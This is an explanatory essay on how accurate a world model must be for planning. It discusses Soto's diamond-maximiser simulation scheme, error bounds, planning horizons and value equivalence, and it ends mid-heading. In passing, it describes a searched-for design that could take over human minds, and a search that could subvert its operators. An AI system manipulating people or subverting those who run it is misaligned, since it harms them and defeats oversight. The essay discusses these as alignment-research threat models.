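# How accurate a world model must be: thresholds, robustness and the value of extra precision

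## The claim that a simulator needs only threshold accuracy

A world model describes the state of some part of the world and the rules for how that state changes. People use world models to predict the results of actions. Weather services, spacecraft navigators and robotics laboratories all depend on them. Every such model is wrong somewhere. For example, nobody can measure every molecule of the atmosphere, and no computer could store the measurements. Anyone who plans with a model therefore has to ask how large its errors can be before the plans fail.

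In 2022 Martín Soto, a graduate student in mathematical logic who works on AI safety, argued that a simulator for planning the future of the entire universe would need only enough accuracy to get basic facts about physics, diamonds and Earth right. Past that threshold, he thought, more accuracy would do almost no good and might do harm.

### World models, accuracy and precision

A simulation of a thrown ball is about the simplest useful example of a world model. The state is the ball's position and velocity. The laws of change are gravity and, if the builder includes it, air resistance. The initial conditions are the ball's position and velocity when it leaves the hand. A computer uses these to calculate the ball's position and velocity a hundredth of a second later, then repeats the step from there until the ball lands.

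A physicist can write a simulator's laws by hand. An engineer can instead record thousands of throws and train a neural network on them, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the recordings. Nobody writes gravity into the network, but its predictions have to agree with gravity wherever the recordings do. Both kinds of simulator count as world models here.

Choosing an action requires an objective and a planner as well as a predictive model. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical system that builds a causal model of its universe from data, works out the probable outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. The objective is the quantity used to rate outcomes, and the planner is the procedure that runs plans through the model,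 scores them and picks one. For the ball, the objective might be closeness to a target, and the planner might try every throwing angle in steps of one degree. Soares worries that a system with a good model but a bad objective will efficiently produce the wrong result. If the model is bad instead, the system picks a plan that scores well in simulation and then fails in the world.

"Bad" here means inaccurate, which is easy to confuse with imprecise. Accuracy, which many writers call fidelity, is how closely a model's predictions match the world. Precision is how many digits, or how fine a grid, the model uses, whether or not those digits are right. For example, Earth's mean radius is about 6,371 kilometres. An estimate of 6,482.193047 kilometres is more precise than an estimate of 6,400 but less accurate, because it is off by 111 kilometres rather than 29.

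Extra digits can be correct and still add little useful information. Earth's radius is about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles, so a mean radius correct to the metre does not give the distance from a particular beach to the centre. For many purposes, a rounded radius is enough. A navigator who used 6,400 kilometres to calculate the length of a 10,000-kilometre flight would overestimate it by about 45 kilometres, which is less than the effect of a modest headwind.

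### The diamond problem

Soto's claim grew out of a puzzle that removes most practical limits. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could, given an impossibly large but finite computer. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely. A carbon atom counts if it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score of a whole history of the universe is the total proper time (time as defined in relativity) that all carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

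Much of the difficulty of directing a powerful machine seems to come from the complexity of human values, and much of the rest from limited computing power. Yudkowsky wanted to see what would stay hard if the first problem were removed and the second nearly removed. By his account, a great deal would, because the program runs on a physical machine inside the universe it is reasoning about, may meet other agents, and cannot be told the true laws of physics in advance. It also has to identify diamond in its own model, whatever that model is made of.

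A companion article, *Ontology identification*, covers that last difficulty. It also notes that a realistic diamond-making machine, with limited computing power, would represent the world with something like a multi-level map rather than atom by atom, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Unlimited computing power removes that reason for a coarse model, so anyone who settles for one in the diamond problem needs a different reason, such as the one Soto offered.

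Soto's *Brute-forcing the universe*, published on 22 November 2022, expands his answer to an application question for SERI MATS, a seminar and research programme that introduces newcomers to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Vivek Hebbar, who was among the mentors that autumn along with Nate Soares, wrote the questions for applicants, and the post *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces them. In Problem 2, applicants had to describe a scheme for producing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to pursue a goal in almost any domain, that would fill the universe with diamond. Hebbar simplified the task by letting them assume a computer that runs programs arbitrarily fast with any amount of memory, and by making the goal to maximise diamond instead of human values. He also told them to write down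 every difficulty they noticed and to say how the scheme would fail if it did.

### The proposal step by step

His idea is to simulate every possible design for a machine, count the diamond that each one eventually leads to, and build the winner.

In Soto's proposal, physicists first write a simulator from the best laws they have. Because quantum mechanics and general relativity do not yet fit together, he asks for a simulation at the level of molecules, electricity and gravitation rather than elementary particles, with measured regularities standing in for the underlying quantum behaviour. He calls this level "macroscopic", stretching the word to include molecules. It ordinarily describes facts about large collections of matter, such as mass or temperature, that many different microscopic arrangements share. He expects the physicists to reach an acceptable threshold of accuracy, not arbitrary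 accuracy, and thinks that unlimited computing power for testing candidate laws makes this plausible.

A simulator of this kind can run many universes, so the physicists must identify ours. They enter approximate facts about it: one region contains an amount of some material within a given range, another contains between five and ten billion roughly human-shaped physical systems, and the universe looked roughly a certain way seconds after the Big Bang. Sensors across the Earth add exact readings, such as the frequency of light arriving at a given moment. The computer then runs every initial condition that resembles the early universe forward for billions of years and discards any history that contradicts a fact or a reading.

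Soto expects many histories to survive. They should be very similar for Earth and its neighbourhood and differ in details like the velocity of one molecule three billion light-years away, so the computer can average the diamond count over them. If no history survives, or the survivors are completely different from one another, a fact is wrong, a sensor has failed or the physics is wrong, and the physicists revise and try again.

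A simulation that ran up to the day of the machine's construction would have to include the computer running it, and that simulated computer would have to run the same simulation, without end. Soto avoids this regress with a sealed box that lets through as little heat, matter and information as possible. One compartment holds the computer and the other holds a supercomputer with its memory wiped. The supercomputer's memory has finitely many possible configurations, and each is a candidate design. For each candidate, the simulator treats the inside of the box as a near-void until the box is opened, then inserts the finished design and continues simulating the universe.

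The score is the amount of diamond in that future, either at one chosen date or summed over all time. Summing over all time is a problem if the universe never ends. A simulated universe with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so he proposes dividing the diamond in the repeating cycle by the cycle's length. He admits that small errors could be especially damaging here, for instance by putting the simulation into a cycle that the real universe would never enter.

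He expects the model to contain many small mistakes even after the physicists approve it, so he does not rely on a single run. The computer also scores each design in perturbed worlds, which are copies of the model with small random changes to the state of a molecule, a particle or some larger cluster of matter. If D(d, W) is the diamond that design d leads to in world W, the final score is a weighted average:

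score(d) = w₁·D(d, W₁) + w₂·D(d, W₂) + … + wₙ·D(d, Wₙ)

Worlds with more changes get a smaller weight w, because Soto assumes the unperturbed model is broadly right. Physicists inspect the set of perturbed worlds beforehand to reduce the chance that a few very strange ones dominate the sum. A mechanism inside the box then writes the highest-scoring design into the supercomputer's memory, and the box opens.

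This procedure doesn't require the winner to be intelligent. The winner might be a pattern that takes over the mind of any human who sees it and makes them care only about diamonds. Soto still expects an AGI to win, for the same reason he thinks a rough simulator is enough.

### The argument for a threshold

The argument has four premises.

1. The objective, the amount of diamond, depends on macroscopic facts.
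2. Physicists can model those facts well enough.
3. A small design that must act across a vast universe cannot store or rely on fine detail about that universe.
4. Averaging scores over perturbed worlds selects designs that do not rely on such detail.

The third premise is that the box has limited storage. It is smaller than the Earth, and a list of every distant molecule's position and speed would not come close to fitting inside it. The winning design must therefore be a highly compressed, general method for turning matter into diamond under whatever conditions it meets, with few assumptions about them. Those assumptions will be broad, and Soto thinks the simulator very likely has them right. As an illustration, he considers a second search that counts only the diamond in the nearer half of the observable universe. He expects it to return nearly the same design, because in both cases the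 territory is so much larger than the machine that the best strategy is an all-purpose agent that decides on the spot what to do with each region.

The fourth premise filters out contraptions that work only if a particular cloud of gas drifts in a particular direction. Such a contraption fails in the perturbed worlds where the cloud drifts elsewhere, which lowers its average score. An agent that observes where the cloud has gone and responds will score well in all the perturbed worlds.

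Soto concludes from this that threshold accuracy suffices. He adds that accuracy beyond the threshold barely improves the outcome, because the averaging is meant to make the search ignore the details that extra accuracy would supply. He also makes the stronger claim that an overly accurate model would be counterproductive, but this does not follow from the weaker one. He seems to worry that a search with a near-perfect model could settle on an elaborate fixed mechanism tuned to accidents of our universe, where a less exact model would have led it towards a general agent. In a footnote, though, he grants that with a perfectly accurate model such a mechanism might well make more diamond than a general agent would, so perfect accuracy could still be useful if diamond is all that counts.

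Soto concedes that stopping early has another cost, because the simulator's physics is fixed once the search begins. If some undiscovered law allowed carbon to pack more tightly, a design that exploited it would do badly in a simulator without that law, and the search would pass it over. He adds that a machine with fixed laws of physics may not count as a truly general intelligence.

He gave the whole scheme about a 30% chance of working if no important problem existed beyond those he had discussed, and at most 15% once he allowed for problems he had probably missed. The size of the search worried him more than ordinary inaccuracy did, because so large a search could turn up simulated worlds or designs that subvert the people or the computer running it. He also said that the scheme cannot carry over to real computers, because nothing of the method is left without unlimited computing power.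 He valued it for showing which difficulties remain even when computing power is unlimited.

Few people discussed the argument. By late 2024 the post had 9 points from readers' votes and 2 comments on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. Soto's critique of another researcher's alignment scheme, posted nine days earlier, had 28 points and 8 comments, and his February 2024 essay on decision theory had 128 points and 43 comments. The threshold claim has therefore been tested little by criticism.

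The question of how accurate a model must be is much older and more ordinary than the diamond problem. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions, and halving its time step to match, multiplies the arithmetic by sixteen. A robotics team that wants a better learned simulator needs more recordings and more training. Even in Soto's imagined case, where computing costs nothing, building the simulator takes a huge amount of work by physicists, which he thought might finish fairly quickly or take many decades. All of these people have to stop improving the model at some point and act on it, and when they should stop depends as much on the objective and the planner as on the model. Someone throwing a ball at a barn door can ignore air resistance, but the same model may not be accurate enough for hitting a coin on a distant fence post.

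## When a model error changes a decision

The person throwing at the barn door and the person throwing at the coin can use the same simulator, and its mistakes may spoil only one of the throws. A mistake matters if it changes which plan the planner picks. It has to pass through several stages before it can do that, and people call it "model error" at every stage.

### Four things called error

Suppose the simulator uses 9.7 metres per second squared for gravity instead of 9.8. This is a parameter error, a wrong number in an otherwise correct law. After the first step, a hundredth of a second after release, the predicted velocity is off by a thousandth of a metre per second. This is the one-step error. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so the errors add up, and after two seconds the simulated ball is 20 centimetres too high. A prediction many steps long is called a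 rollout, and the 20 centimetres are its rollout error.

The planner compares throws only by their scores, so a model error can change its choice only by changing a score. Suppose a throw scores 1 for hitting a barn door three metres high and 0 for missing. If the throw is aimed at the middle of the door, an error of 20 centimetres in the predicted point of impact doesn't change the score. If the target is a coin, the same error can turn a predicted hit into a miss, so the model predicts a score of 1 when the actual score is 0.

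Errors can also cancel each other out. If a simulator makes gravity too weak and air resistance too strong, the first error carries the ball too far and the second stops it short, so some throws still land in the right place. Even an error in the scores does no harm if the model overrates every throw by the same amount, because the best throw still scores highest.

### From score error to loss

A short argument connects the error in the scores to the quality of the choice. Let Q(p) be the true score of a plan p, and let q(p) be the score the model gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than some amount ε, whatever the plan. The planner picks plan a, which has the highest score in the model, while plan b is the best in the real world. Then

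Q(a) ≥ q(a) − ε ≥ q(b) − ε ≥ Q(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because no score is off by more than ε. The middle step holds because a's score under the model is at least as high as b's. The loss, meaning how much worse the chosen plan does than the best available one, is therefore at most 2ε.

The decision margin is the true difference in score between the best plan and the next best. If the margin is greater than 2ε, every plan except the best has a loss greater than 2ε. The planner cannot pick a plan with a loss that large, so it picks the best plan and its loss is zero. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states both parts of this result for software agents that write many candidate programs and have to decide which ones to run for hours.

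The factor of two cannot be improved in general. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its world model, proves this with a choice between two actions. One action is worth 2 points and the other 0, but the model rates both at 1, so each score is off by 1. If the planner breaks the tie the wrong way, it loses 2 points, twice the error in each score.

The argument depends only on the errors in two scores, the best plan's and the chosen plan's. But nobody knows in advance which plans those will be, so a guarantee has to cover every plan the planner might pick. That is harder when the planner considers more plans.

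The accuracy threshold is the level of model error below which the loss is zero, or small enough to accept, for a given objective and planner. Getting exactly the right choice and getting a good enough choice require different thresholds:

- For the right choice, it is enough that score errors stay below half the decision margin.
- For a good enough choice, it is enough that they stay below half the largest loss anyone would accept.

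Suppose two designs for a diamond-making machine would actually make 70 tonnes and 60 tonnes. The margin is 10 tonnes, so the better design is guaranteed to score higher if the error in each score is below 5 tonnes. If the designs would make 70 tonnes and 69.9 tonnes, the same guarantee requires errors below 50 kilograms. But an owner who can accept making 2 tonnes less than the best design would make only needs errors below 1 tonne, however close the designs are.

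Soto's search needs the second kind of threshold. Its candidates are all the possible contents of a computer's memory, and presumably many of them differ by only a few bits and lead to almost the same amount of diamond. The margin between the top two would then be close to zero, and no simulator that physicists could write would reliably tell them apart, but picking the wrong one would lose almost no diamond.

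Both thresholds assume that the planner picks the plan with the highest score. If it only gets within some distance of the highest score, that distance adds to the possible loss. A strange enough planner can make the loss large however small the model's error is. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three actions, the first two worth nothing and the third worth, say, 100 points. The planner takes the second action if the model gives the first any score above zero, and otherwise takes the third. If the model rates the first action at 0.001 instead of 0, the planner loses all 100 points. Few engineers would write such a rule on purpose, but a planner learned from data and never inspected could contain something similar.

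### Why no single accuracy figure is enough

Zhu and colleagues also give an example in which an arbitrarily small error reverses the ranking of two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 1/2. Action B succeeds with probability 1/2 − εₚ/2, but the model predicts 1/2 + εₚ/2. Here εₚ is the error in a prediction rather than in a score, measured as the largest gap between the true and predicted probability of any event (the total variation distance). However small εₚ is, the model ranks B above A, although A is more likely to succeed.

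The reversal barely lowers the agent's average score, though. The tiny error could reverse the ranking only because the two actions were nearly equal. If success is worth 100 points and εₚ is 0.01, the agent gets 49.5 points on average instead of 50. As εₚ shrinks, the loss shrinks in proportion. Where plans vary smoothly, as throwing angles do, it can shrink faster, with the square of the error.

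In their opposite example, the model never predicts the full state correctly but still scores every plan correctly. The state after each action has two parts. The first part determines the reward, and the model predicts its probabilities exactly. One action succeeds with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, both in the model and in the world. The second part affects nothing. It could be an indicator lamp that is always off in the world and always on in the model. The lamp makes the total variation distance between the predicted and actual state distributions 1, the largest possible, but the planner loses no reward.

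Even within a single task, a model can be accurate enough for one comparison and misleading for another. Suppose the choice includes a third action, so that the first succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with slightly less than 1/4, and the third with 3/4. A model whose only error is to put the second slightly above 1/4 will correctly prefer the third action to the first but wrongly prefer the second to the first.

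So no level of accuracy short of perfection guarantees the right choice in every task, and no particular level is always necessary. People who build simulations have argued about this for decades. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasted two traditions. Classical statistics set absolute standards, such as a minimum correlation between simulated and historical values, and a model that fell short lacked "validity" whatever its use. Decision theory offered an alternative based on the value of information.

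Pursuing an absolute standard can make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which a program's log contains one bit that records success and ten that record unimportant things. Their deliberately crude model has to assign a single probability to all eleven bits.

| | True chance of success | True chance that each unimportant bit is 1 | Probability in the best overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|
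| Program 1 | 80% | 10% | about 16% |
| Program 2 | 30% | 90% | about 85% |

The model that fits the logs best ranks the worse program higher every time, while the same crude model fitted only to the success bit ranks the better one higher. A more flexible model would avoid this mistake, so the example shows what can happen when a model has too little capacity to get everything right. It does not show that training for accuracy usually leads to worse decisions.

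Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Should Models Be Accurate?*, argue that perfect accuracy may not be the most useful goal even when it is achievable. If several states have the same future, a model that merges them lets a learning program update its estimates for all of them at once. With an accurate simulator, the program would have to update each one separately. The final estimates are the same, but the merged model requires fewer calculations.

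One practical response is to act on a model only when a plan's predicted advantage is larger than the possible error in that advantage. Zhu and colleagues tested such a rule in small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. Over 11,520 decisions, it reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. The data needed to certify a choice grew with roughly the inverse square of the margin, so half the margin required about four times as much data. The researchers could calculate every plan's true score in these small worlds, but that is rarely possible outside a simulation.

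### How errors grow with the length of a plan

Most real plans take many steps, and a small error at each step can become a large error in the score. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most εₚ at every step, a plan lasts H steps (the horizon), and each step earns between 0 and R points.

Imagine the world and the model as two runs that start from the same state. At each transition they part ways with probability at most εₚ. After t transitions they have parted with probability at most tεₚ, so the expected reward at that point is off by at most R·tεₚ. Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives the bound that Zhu and colleagues use:

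score error ≤ ½H(H − 1)Rεₚ

The reward lost to model error can grow roughly with the square of the planning horizon, because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong and more reward left to lose each time.

With εₚ = 0.001 and at most 1 point per step, the score of a 100-step plan can be off by about 5 points out of a possible 100, and the score of a 1,000-step plan by about 500 out of 1,000. The loss can be twice the score error, so at 1,000 steps the guarantee doesn't rule out losing nearly every point.

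The formula also gives the model accuracy needed to guarantee the right choice at a given margin. If the margin is 1 point in a 100-step task, εₚ has to be below about 0.0001. If it is 10 points in a 1,000-step task, which is the same share of the total, εₚ has to be below about 0.00001.

These are worst cases, in which one wrong step spoils every later step. Zhu and colleagues describe a chain of states that nearly reaches the bound when εₚ is small. In the real world, every step after the first earns the full reward, while in the model each step has a small chance of leading to a dead end, where the reward is zero from then on. The errors all shift the score in the same direction and are never corrected. In ordinary tasks, errors usually do less damage. Some cancel, others concern irrelevant parts of the state, and many fade. If a model of a heated room misses a window opened for ten seconds,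 a working thermostat will have removed almost all trace of the mistake an hour later.

The formula overstates even the worst case when plans are long, because it keeps adding εₚ at every step even though two runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the exact worst case by tracking how much the two runs still have in common. For εₚ = 0.001, their formula gives about 4.8 points out of 100 for the short plan and 368 out of 1,000 for the long one. The correction barely changes the figure for the short plan but lowers the figure for the long one by about a quarter.

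The simulation lemma, the older result they improve on, comes from reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn to act from rewards. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how a machine can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. The usual version has no fixed last step. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Then 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

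*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the score error again grows with the square of this horizon, while errors in predicting rewards affect the score less. If a model predicts every state correctly but gets each step's reward wrong by 0.001 points, its total is off by at most 0.1 points after 100 steps and 1 point after 1,000.

Soto's simulator would run through billions of years, so a bound of this kind doesn't support his claim. His claim requires most errors to fade or to have no effect on the amount of diamond. He expects the search to find an adaptable agent, which would probably make some errors fade because it could correct for surprises.

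### Planning less far ahead with a worse model

A planner can limit the damage from a poor model by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied planners that are judged on long-run reward but can plan with a shorter horizon. Their bound on the loss has two parts: one from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the horizon gets longer, and one from errors in the model, which grows. The best horizon is usually intermediate, and gets longer as the model improves.

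They explain the second part as a form of overfitting, which means fitting accidents in a small set of data as if they were real patterns. If a planner maximizes only the next reward, its best policy (a rule for which action to take in each state) doesn't depend on predictions about later states. As the horizon grows, more policies could turn out to be best, depending on the model's predictions. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be the best one. A planner with little data then has many chances to pick a policy that looks good only by accident.

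Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. They judged every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. They built each model from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. On average, the best discount factor for planning was below 0.65, or less than three steps ahead, and it rose with more data.

The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a standard test problem for planners. The simulator was accurate, but the planner could sample only a limited number of possible futures from it. A moderate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

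How much a planner loses by looking only a few steps ahead depends on the problem. In the random problems, the effects of different actions probably become hard to tell apart within a few steps, so ignoring the distant future loses little. But a diamond maker that looked only three steps ahead would never build its first factory, because the payoff would come later than that. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari assumed an accurate model to study this loss separately from model error, and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit it.

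### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position for different reasons. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can prove that a simulation model's assumptions are true, and that good past performance does not guarantee good future performance. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, adds that scientists usually know from the start that some of those assumptions are false. She thinks they should instead test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

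Parker calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

Her main example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. It is meant to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method under normal conditions, including a climate like today's. Adequacy depends on all of these together, so a change of user or method can make an adequate model inadequate. She also defines a model's fitness, which comes in degrees, for purposes that can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent.

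The decision margin helps explain when a model like this is adequate. Suppose the hazardous level is 3 metres and the model's errors never exceed half a metre. The forecasters can then misjudge whether a surge will be hazardous only when its true height is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. The model could be adequate for a coast where few surges fall in that range and inadequate for one where many do, even though its errors are equally large on both.

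Climate scientists already judge models in this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave less weight to some models, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

One objection is that a model might be adequate by luck. A climate scientist could use a poor model to ask whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and happen to get the right answer. Parker accepts that the model was adequate in that instance, but replies that luck is unlikely to make a model adequate for a whole type of use, unless the type covers only a few cases. If a storm-surge model is right about almost every storm, it probably represents the underlying processes accurately enough.

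This is a good reply, but it only covers conditions like those in which the model has proved reliable. A climate model's success in today's climate is weaker evidence that it will be accurate in a much warmer one, and a planner may choose plans that lead to conditions in which nobody has tested the model.

Another difficulty is that the people who make a model or dataset may not know how others will use it. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) argues that scientists should judge data, like models, by its adequacy for particular purposes. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses a case from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes, to argue that this standard can fail when one group generates the data and another uses it. The builders of a general-purpose simulator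 are in much the same position as the group that generates the data. They cannot work out the margin of a decision that nobody has described to them yet, so they have to rely on general measures of accuracy and leave each user to check whether the model is accurate enough for their decision.

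## Which details of the world an objective depends on

A tonne of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁸ carbon atoms. If a simulator misses a million of them, the mass it predicts is off by about two parts in 10²³, which no scale could detect. Soto's first premise, that the amount of diamond depends on macroscopic facts, draws on observations like this. If the premise holds, physicists can leave most of the world's detail out of a simulator without changing which design the search picks.

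The premise contains two claims. The first is that the amount of diamond at a given moment is a macroscopic fact, which is true almost by definition because a vast number of arrangements of atoms contain the same amount. The second is that macroscopic facts about the world today are enough to predict how much diamond a design will eventually make. This could be false, because a detail unrelated to diamond today might affect how much exists later.

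### Value equivalence

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a precise way of saying that two models differ only in details that don't matter. Many planning programs use a value function v, which gives each state a number for the total reward a policy will collect from there on. They calculate it by repeated updates. The update for a state s is

new v(s) = average of [r + γ·v(s′)]

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows and γ is the discount factor. The model supplies r and the probabilities of each s′, so it affects the plan only through these updates. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v, if both models give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

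The indicator lamp in Zhu and colleagues' example is always off in the world and always on in the model. Any function v that ignores the lamp has the same update in both, so the model is value equivalent to the world for those functions. If we add a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the model is no longer value equivalent, because that function's updates differ between the world and the model.

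Each new policy or function can disqualify more models in this way. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, as they must when a model has to serve every conceivable objective, only the true model qualifies. If the planner can't represent the true model, none qualifies. A small set of functions can also be enough to rule out every model but the true one. In a world with ten states and two actions, 180 transition probabilities can vary freely, but ten functions are enough to fix all of them if none is a weighted sum of the others and the updates have to be right for both actions.

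*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy in a chosen set. Many models qualify even when the set includes every policy. For example, if the state has two parts, x and y, and no policy's value depends on y, a model can make y behave in any way and still qualify. The paper also proves that a policy that is optimal in any of these models is optimal in the real world.

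So a simulator that gets the diamond count right for every candidate design is as useful for choosing a design as a perfect copy of the universe. But the theorem assumes the counts are right and doesn't show that a coarse simulator can produce them. It also requires the model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues point out that if the requirement leaves out a single policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the model may assign it too low a value and the planner may choose a worse policy.

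In Grimm and colleagues' 2020 paper, ignoring irrelevant detail helped most when the models were small. They recorded random actions in simple tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They then fitted some models to predict the next state and others to match value updates, and limited the capacity of both. The models fitted to value updates generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. Lee and colleagues' eleven-bit program log is another example of how ignoring irrelevant detail helps when capacity is limited.

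Often no model a machine can learn will match the true updates exactly. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the model's updates match the true ones within a chosen tolerance, which reduces the number of bits the machine has to learn. They imagine a world of N separate sub-worlds that all respond to the same actions, where the nth sub-world gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They expect a planner that accepts some loss to need only a small fraction of the sub-worlds.

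The size of that fraction depends on how fast the rewards shrink. A million sub-worlds could together yield at most about 14.4 points per step, with up to 6.9 of these coming from the sub-worlds after the first thousand. Each neglected sub-world is worth less than a thousandth of a point, but together they could be worth almost half the total. A simulator's builders therefore can't dismiss a whole class of details just because each one is tiny.

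### Equal errors in different places

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, compared models that had the same total error but in different parts of the state. They used a gridworld, an artificial world of eight by eight cells, where an agent has to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps.

Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the outcome: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which never affect it, are a colour bit that stays fixed throughout a run, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

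The researchers tested 55 models. Seven were neural networks trained on recorded steps. The other 48 applied the true rules and then added random noise to each predicted state, combining eight levels of noise in the relevant variables with six in the irrelevant ones. The researchers used the same kind of planner with every model. It scored the final state of every possible action sequence up to a fixed length, took the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the true state. It planned four steps ahead with the noisy models, comparing 256 sequences, and two steps ahead with the neural networks.

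Total error was the squared prediction error averaged over all twelve variables and ten steps. Relevant error counted only the six variables that matter. The researchers ranked the models by each error and by how often the agent reached the goal. A rank correlation of −1 means that less error always went with more success, and 0 means there was no such tendency. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. Among the 48 noisy models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

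Two of the noisy models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the first, which had noise only in irrelevant variables, and 37% of the time with the second, which had most of its error in relevant variables. With a perfect model, it also succeeded 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result is true by definition, since their planner never uses the irrelevant variables and so could not have been harmed by noise in them. The more informative finding is that the usual measure of accuracy is a poor predictor of success, even in a world this simple. Noise in the irrelevant variables could make total error about 90 times larger without lowering the agent's success rate by even one percentage point.

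### Why success stays flat and then collapses

When the noise was in the relevant variables, the success rate stayed at 97% while the noise was small, then dropped quickly as it grew.

| Noise per step in relevant variables, in cells | Chance that a coordinate is in the wrong cell after four steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.10 | about 1% | 97% |
| 0.15 | about 10% | 93% |
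| 0.20 | about 21% | 85% |
| 0.25 | about 32% | 69% |
| 0.30 | about 40% | 46% |
| 0.35 | about 48% | 37% |

The flat part comes from rounding. The planner looks up the score of a predicted state in a table with one entry per cell, so it rounds each coordinate to the nearest cell. If the agent's true position is the centre of a cell, rounding removes any error of less than half a cell, and the score is exactly right. Wang and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions always round to the correct cells leads to the same choices as a perfect model. Half a cell is the threshold for errors in position, much as half the decision margin is for errors in scores.

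The collapse starts well before the noise per step reaches half a cell, because the noise builds up during a rollout. Four independent errors of 0.2 cells add up to a typical error of 0.4 cells, and about a fifth of these combined errors are larger than half a cell. The middle column of the table follows from this calculation. A planner that looks fewer steps ahead accumulates less noise, and in the experiment it tolerated noise that ruined a deeper search.

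Soto's argument needs a threshold like this one, below which a better model doesn't help the agent. But this threshold exists because the planner divides the world into cells. Where scores vary smoothly with the plan, as with throwing angles, the loss usually shrinks gradually as the model improves.

### Finding the relevant details

Which details are relevant depends on the task. Wang and colleagues made a second task in the same gridworld, in which the colour bit determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. They compared a model with noise in the colour bit to a model with the same noise in the flipping bit. The model with the noisy colour bit had the lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both models succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. With the same models, the success rate in the new task fell to 82% for the noisy colour bit, mostly because the agent walked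 into the hazard, and stayed at 97% for the noisy flipping bit.

Even an average error over the right variables can hide a failure to predict a rare event that the objective depends on. The researchers trained one neural network on 12,000 random steps, in which the agent picked up the key very few times. The network never learned that picking up the key changes the carrying variable from 0 to 1. It predicted 0.19 instead, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so every plan to go through the door appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet because pickups were so rare, the network's average error in the carrying variable was slightly lower than that of a network trained on better data.

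Relevant error also failed to rank the seven neural networks in the main comparison by success. Its correlation with success was +0.43, when it should have been negative. Total error's correlation was also positive, although seven networks are too few to conclude much. The network with the lowest relevant error of all succeeded only 4% of the time. The researchers had trained it on the relevant variables alone, and they say its rollouts drifted into states unlike those in its training data. The strong correlations in the study therefore come mainly from the 48 models whose noise the researchers controlled.

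They knew which variables were relevant because they had designed the world. When they instead estimated relevance from a learned model, by changing one variable at a time and watching the predicted value, the method put about 40% of the total weight on irrelevant variables. The resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Adding just the colour bit to the correct list of six was enough to weaken the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Soto's physicists would be better placed because they already know a lot about carbon, but they would still need to know what matters for diamond before leaving anything out.

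### Why large-scale behaviour depends on few numbers

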